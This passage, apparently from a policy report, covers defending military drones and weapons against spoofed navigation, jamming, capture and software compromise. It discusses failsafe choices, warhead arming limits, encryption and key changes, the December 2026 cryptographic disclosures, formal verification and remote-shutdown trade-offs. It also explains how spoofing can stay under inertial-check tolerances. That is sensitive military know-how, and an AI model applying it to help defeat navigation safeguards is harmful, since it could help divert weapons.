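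Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered civilian receivers digitally signed navigation data. The signatures let a suitable receiver reject forged data, but they do not by themselves stop an adversary from replaying genuine signals. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues warned that the signature schemes then on offer for GPS would have left five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than eight kilometres in that time. They also proposed a laboratory test with four standard attacks, which a navigation system would pass only if it detected each attack or was unaffected by it.

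Inertial sensors provide a check that an adversary cannot reach by radio, but only for a while. A small constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error that, on a short flight, grows roughly as:

position error ≈ ½ × *b* × *t*²

An acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared puts the inertial position about 45 metres off after five minutes and 180 metres off after ten. The software has to tolerate at least that much disagreement between the inertial and satellite positions, or it will raise false alarms. An adversary can gradually falsify the satellite position while staying within this tolerance, so the check only limits how far and how fast they can move the vehicle without raising an alarm.

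Camera navigation compares the ground below with stored pictures or maps, and its errors do not build up over time in the same way. It works poorly over the sea, in cloud or after snow has changed the landscape. The stored maps also show a captor where the vehicle was going. Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems*, recommend checking the motion sensors against navigation on board the drone and comparing reports from the whole fleet on the ground. Small drones have little computing power and battery life to spare, and their own manoeuvres can trigger false alarms, so the ground comparison often puts less strain on them.

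Field evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that these protections reduce diversions without ending them. Ukrainian drones were still straying into Baltic airspace in late November 2026, although most of those sent against nearby targets did not. Russia has fitted its Shahed drones with antenna arrays that suppress signals from the direction of a jammer, and Ukrainian specialists found arrays with 16 elements in 2025, up from four in earlier models. Yet in September 2026 Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently pushed a Russian Gerbera drone into Lithuania. Neither government publishes how many of its drones carried which protection, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

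### Fibre-optic guidance

A drone on a fibre-optic cable has no radio command link to jam, seize or intercept, and its operator gives off no radio signal that would reveal their position. The pilot usually steers by video, so false satellite navigation signals have little effect.

The rapid spread of these drones in Ukraine's National Guard is good evidence that units under heavy jamming prefer cable to radio. It does not show how often the drones reach their targets, and part of the growth may be due to cheaper cable or larger deliveries.

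The fibre-optic cable's weight leaves less capacity for the battery and warhead. The cable can snag or break, it limits the drone's range to a few tens of kilometres at most, and enemy scouts can follow it along the ground back to the crew. An adversary can still shoot the drone down, break into the control station or tamper with the spools before delivery. Fibre is therefore a strong protection for short-range attack drones but no use for long-range strike drones or patrol boats.

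### Choosing a failsafe

An adversary who can jam a link can trigger the failsafe at any time, so the owner should choose a failsafe whose result would be tolerable whenever it happened.

| Failsafe | Where it helps | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Saves the vehicle and its recordings after a simple loss of the link | With a false position, it "returns" to the wrong place; it can also lead the enemy to the base |
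| Land | Ends a flight over people before the vehicle drifts further | Gives the vehicle to whoever is nearest, or leaves explosives beside a building |
| Continue | Completes the mission despite jamming near the target | Nobody can call the vehicle back, and a navigation error can carry it into another country |
| Self-destruct | Keeps secret equipment from a captor | Injures people below, destroys evidence and lets a jammer destroy drones cheaply |

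Automatic self-destruction wastes drones because most lost links are harmless. Suppose that 95 of every 100 drones that lose their link would get home and the enemy would capture the other five. Self-destruction would sacrifice those 95 to keep five from the enemy, so it makes sense only if each capture would hurt the owner more than losing 19 drones, not counting the captured drone itself. That could easily be true of a stealth aircraft, but not of a cheap quadcopter.

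The trigger can also fail. If the Iranian engineer's account of the RQ-170 was right, the drone's navigation system placed it at its own base when it landed in Iran, so a device set to destroy it outside friendly territory would not have gone off.

One setting is rarely best for the whole flight. A planner can set the drone to return while it is over friendly territory, self-destruct or erase its data deep in enemy territory, and come down in water or on empty land near a neutral border. The response should also depend on what has failed. A drone that has lost only its link can fly home, but it may be unable to navigate there if its position data is also unreliable.

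For a drone with a warhead, the planner can allow arming only within a set area and a set time after launch. If the area check uses satellite position alone, a false signal that shows the drone over its target would defeat it, so the check should also require a matching position from inertial sensors or a camera. With these limits, some warheads will fail to arm over the real target, leaving more unexploded drones for the enemy to study.

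### Reducing what a thief can use

Encrypting a drone's recordings does little good if the captor finds the key in the same aircraft. Public-key cryptography can avoid this by using a pair of linked keys. The drone encrypts the recordings with a public key, and only a computer at the base holds the private key needed to decrypt them. A captor then can't read the recordings, even if nobody had time to erase them. However, the drone can't replay its recordings for the crew during the flight.

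Storing less data on the drone is a cheaper way to limit the harm from data theft. A thief can take at most a day of video from a drone that keeps only its current flight, compared with 30 times as much from one that keeps a month of recordings. But the owner loses old footage that might have been useful.

Shrestha and colleagues note that a drone's emergency procedures may include deleting sensitive flight data. If the recordings are encrypted, erasing the short key makes them just as unreadable as erasing every recording would, and takes far less time. Erasure has the same trigger problem as self-destruction, and it may leave an owner who recovers the drone without evidence of an attack.

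Changing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one stays useful. If the owner changes them every day, a stolen key works for at most 24 hours, although it may also unlock anything the thief recorded earlier that day. Giving each aircraft its own key keeps one capture from exposing the whole fleet. Both measures add to the work of distributing keys, and that work is part of the reason Predator video went unencrypted for so long. New keys cannot protect designs that someone has already copied, so the main protection for designs is to keep them off poorly secured computers.

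### The encryption findings of December 2026

All these uses of encryption depend on the underlying mathematics being sound. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Each company had discovered them independently during tests of AI models it had not yet released. Because these weaknesses are mathematical, a software patch cannot remove them and owners have to change algorithms. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they plan to switch their own systems to newer standards by the middle of 2027.

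The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. Whether the weaknesses affect any military link is not public.

Three days earlier, NSA (2026) had told owners of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The joint statement confirms that the government was referring to the companies' discoveries and says the post-quantum standards use different mathematics without these weaknesses. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that three US government bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use.

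Otto linked the NSA's advice to papers in which Anthropic had weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though not enough for a practical attack. According to the later joint statement, those papers are unrelated to the newly disclosed weaknesses. The papers still give buyers a reason not to treat the new standards as permanent either. The NSA wants equipment to have enough spare memory and processing power for another change of algorithm.

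The weaknesses are probably in public-key cryptography, because the new standards replace public-key methods and the NSA wants owners to list the public-key algorithms they use. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is right, a drone whose crew loads a shared secret key by hand before take-off may have a safe command link, while the signature on its software updates is at risk. An adversary who could forge that signature could send a false update to every drone of the type, which would be far worse than reading one drone's video.

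Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. The attack does not affect the full version that real systems use.

Update signatures are also among the hardest things to replace. The NSA warns that a device may store the keys for checking its firmware in hardware that can't be updated, so some fielded equipment may need new parts. Otto reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Williams (2026) reports in *Unraveling the Pentagon's quantum problem* that defence agencies have about five years to comply with the executive order behind the wider move to these algorithms.

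According to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), the first of the NSA's six steps is for owners to inventory the cryptography they have. After that, how long the data stays useful is a good guide to what to change next. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Owners should therefore replace the encryption on archives of long-lived secrets, such as aircraft designs and agents' identities, before the encryption on video links. Update signatures should also change before the video links.

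### Keeping defences and fleets working

Separating networks keeps an intruder in one from reaching the others. An air defence battery's launch computers, for example, do not need a connection to the office email. The protection depends on people's habits, such as how they use removable drives, which are thought to have spread the virus at Creech. Separation also slows work, which tempts crews to find ways around it.

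Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that one flaw will stop every machine, but the buyer has to train crews, stock spares and repair flaws for each type. The buyer also has to check whether the types share components, because if they do, the extra spending buys less protection.

With staged updates, the owner first tries new software on a few machines. If five drones out of 100 get a false update and break down immediately, the other 95 can still fly. But an update with a hidden trigger that stays inactive during the trial would reach all 100. The trial also delays genuine repairs to the other 95, so the owner should shorten it when an adversary is already using the flaw.

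A manual fallback makes an outage less severe even when it works much less well than the automated system. Suppose 40 drones attack, and an outage raises the number that get through from 8 to 32. If crews with a telephone and their own sights can stop half of the 40, only 20 get through. People may be too slow to stop fast missiles, and a fallback that nobody practises may not work at all.

The software can have a fallback too. Finner and colleagues built a demonstration that lets a vehicle's operator switch between a full picture that draws on many sources and a simple one that uses a single filtered source. The simple version shows less but gives an adversary fewer ways in. Their system also restarts its programs regularly from a clean copy, which removes malicious code that exists only in memory. To avoid interrupting the operator, it counts down before restarting the main picture and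 lets the operator postpone the restart.

A restart does not repair the flaw that let the intruder in, and it may erase evidence. Finner and colleagues also warn that an overreaction can harm the mission as much as doing nothing. In their example, a crew might keep an important radar running during an attack even though it is probably compromised. Their demonstration ran in a cloud environment, not on a warship, so it is unknown how well the method works with real weapons.

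Crews learn to use these measures by rehearsing them. In one test that GAO reviewed, operators needed outside help to restore their system, and in wartime that help might be days away. Exercises take time away from other training, but they let crews find missing backups and forgotten passwords before an attack.

### HACMS and machine-checked software

Testing can find flaws but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a specified property on every input the proof covers. DARPA tried this on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) project, which began in 2012.

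*The HACMS Program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the project's engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They verified only the most important parts by proof, and used seL4, a small verified operating-system core, to keep the remaining programs apart.

The red team received far more help than an enemy would. They had six weeks and the quadcopter's source code, but could not take it over. On the helicopter, they started with full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. They could disrupt that part but could not reach the flight controls from it. The Norwegian ground vehicle, Tor, had no such barrier between its components when researchers attacked it.

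The HACMS result is strong evidence that separation can contain an intruder. It does not cover jamming, false satellite signals, stolen keys or false orders from a compromised control station, because these can cause harm even when the software works as designed.

Formal verification was rare because it took so much work. The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published the same month, announces a proof covering an entire program on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers. Both projects worked on compiled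 code, so a fault in the compiler, the tool that translates source code for the processor, cannot undermine the result.

Some of Anthropic's proofs show only that a single-threaded test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. They do not cover longer inputs, programs that run several tasks at once, or wrong answers that don't cause a crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. For example, a proof that the Patriot software at Dhahran had no memory errors would not have revealed the rounding error that made it miss the Scud.

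Verification is most worthwhile for small programs that many machines share and that rarely change, such as the code that checks update signatures or separates the camera from the flight controls. It is much less suitable for an AI model that recognises targets, because nobody can define exactly what a tank looks like.

### The dilemma of remote shutdown

A remote shutdown would let an owner stop a hijacked weapon before it did more harm. It would also give an adversary one more thing to attack, and perhaps a way to disable every weapon at once.

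The designer has to decide what the weapon does when its communication link fails. If it keeps going until it receives a genuine stop order, an adversary who has hijacked it can jam that order. If it keeps going only while it receives regular permission, jamming alone can stop the whole fleet. Requiring permission is safer for an armed drone over a city, while relying on a stop order is safer for an interceptor that has to work under heavy jamming. A timer that disarms the weapon after a set period needs no link, but it cannot respond to anything that happens before then.

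A rough calculation shows when a shutdown is worth having. Suppose it would cut the loss from a hijacked fleet from 1,000 units to 100, and an adversary who used it against the owner would cause a loss of 200. It reduces the expected loss only if:

900 × chance of a hijacking > 200 × chance of a hostile shutdown

In this invented case, the shutdown does more harm than good if a hostile shutdown is more than 4.5 times as likely as a hijacking. That is quite possible, because stopping weapons is generally easier than turning them against their owner.

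Designers can reduce the risk from false shutdown orders by giving the shutdown its own key, requiring two people to approve it and letting each order reach only one small group of machines. The order should also be reversible where possible, so that a false one makes drones break off and wait but does not ruin them. These safeguards slow down a genuine shutdown, and a hijacked weapon may do its damage in those extra seconds.

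Buyers of foreign weapons also worry that someone else could disable those weapons. In March 2025 rumours spread in Europe that the United States could remotely disable F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that any such switch existed, and no public evidence contradicts the denial. But the buyers depend on American software updates and spare parts, so the United States could still ground the aircraft, though more slowly, by withholding them.

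### After a suspected compromise

The first sign that a protection has failed is often something a busy crew could dismiss as a fault, so it helps to know what to look for and which ordinary causes to check.

| Protection | Sign that it may have failed | Ordinary cause to check |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | The vehicle's log contains a valid order that nobody sent | Operator error, or clocks that disagree |
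| Navigation checks | Several vehicles in one area drift the same way | Bad map data or a shared software fault |
| Encryption | The enemy repeatedly avoids raids that only the video or plans revealed | Scouts, informers or chance |
| Separated networks | The same unknown file appears on both sides | A legitimate tool that staff installed on both |
| Signed updates | A machine runs software that the maker has no record of releasing | A poorly recorded local repair |
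| Manual fallback | Crews cannot restore the system or reach the next battery during a drill | Absent staff or a broken telephone |

Waiting for proof can be costly, because most of the first steps are cheap and reversible. A reasonable order is:

1. Protect people. Make weapons safe if that does not expose anyone to attack, move those in danger, and warn a neighbouring country if a vehicle may cross its border.
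2. Cover the gap. Ask another battery, aircraft or patrol to take over the task, in case the fault is the start of an attack.
3. Contain the problem. Disconnect the suspect machine and stop updates to others like it. If the machine is a radar that people's lives depend on, the commander may have to keep it running and cut its other connections.
4. Save the evidence. Copy logs and memory before anyone restarts or erases the machine, unless the delay would put people at risk.
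5. Change keys and passwords, and send the new ones by a route that the intruder could not have watched.
6. Tell everyone who shares the affected part, including allies and the supplier, before they read about it in the news.
7. Restore one machine from a copy made before the earliest sign of intrusion, test it away from the network, and then restore the others in stages.
8. Answer the seven severity questions again as evidence comes in. If the owner still cannot explain how the adversary got in, the restored machines may have the same weakness, and their crews should keep the manual fallback ready.
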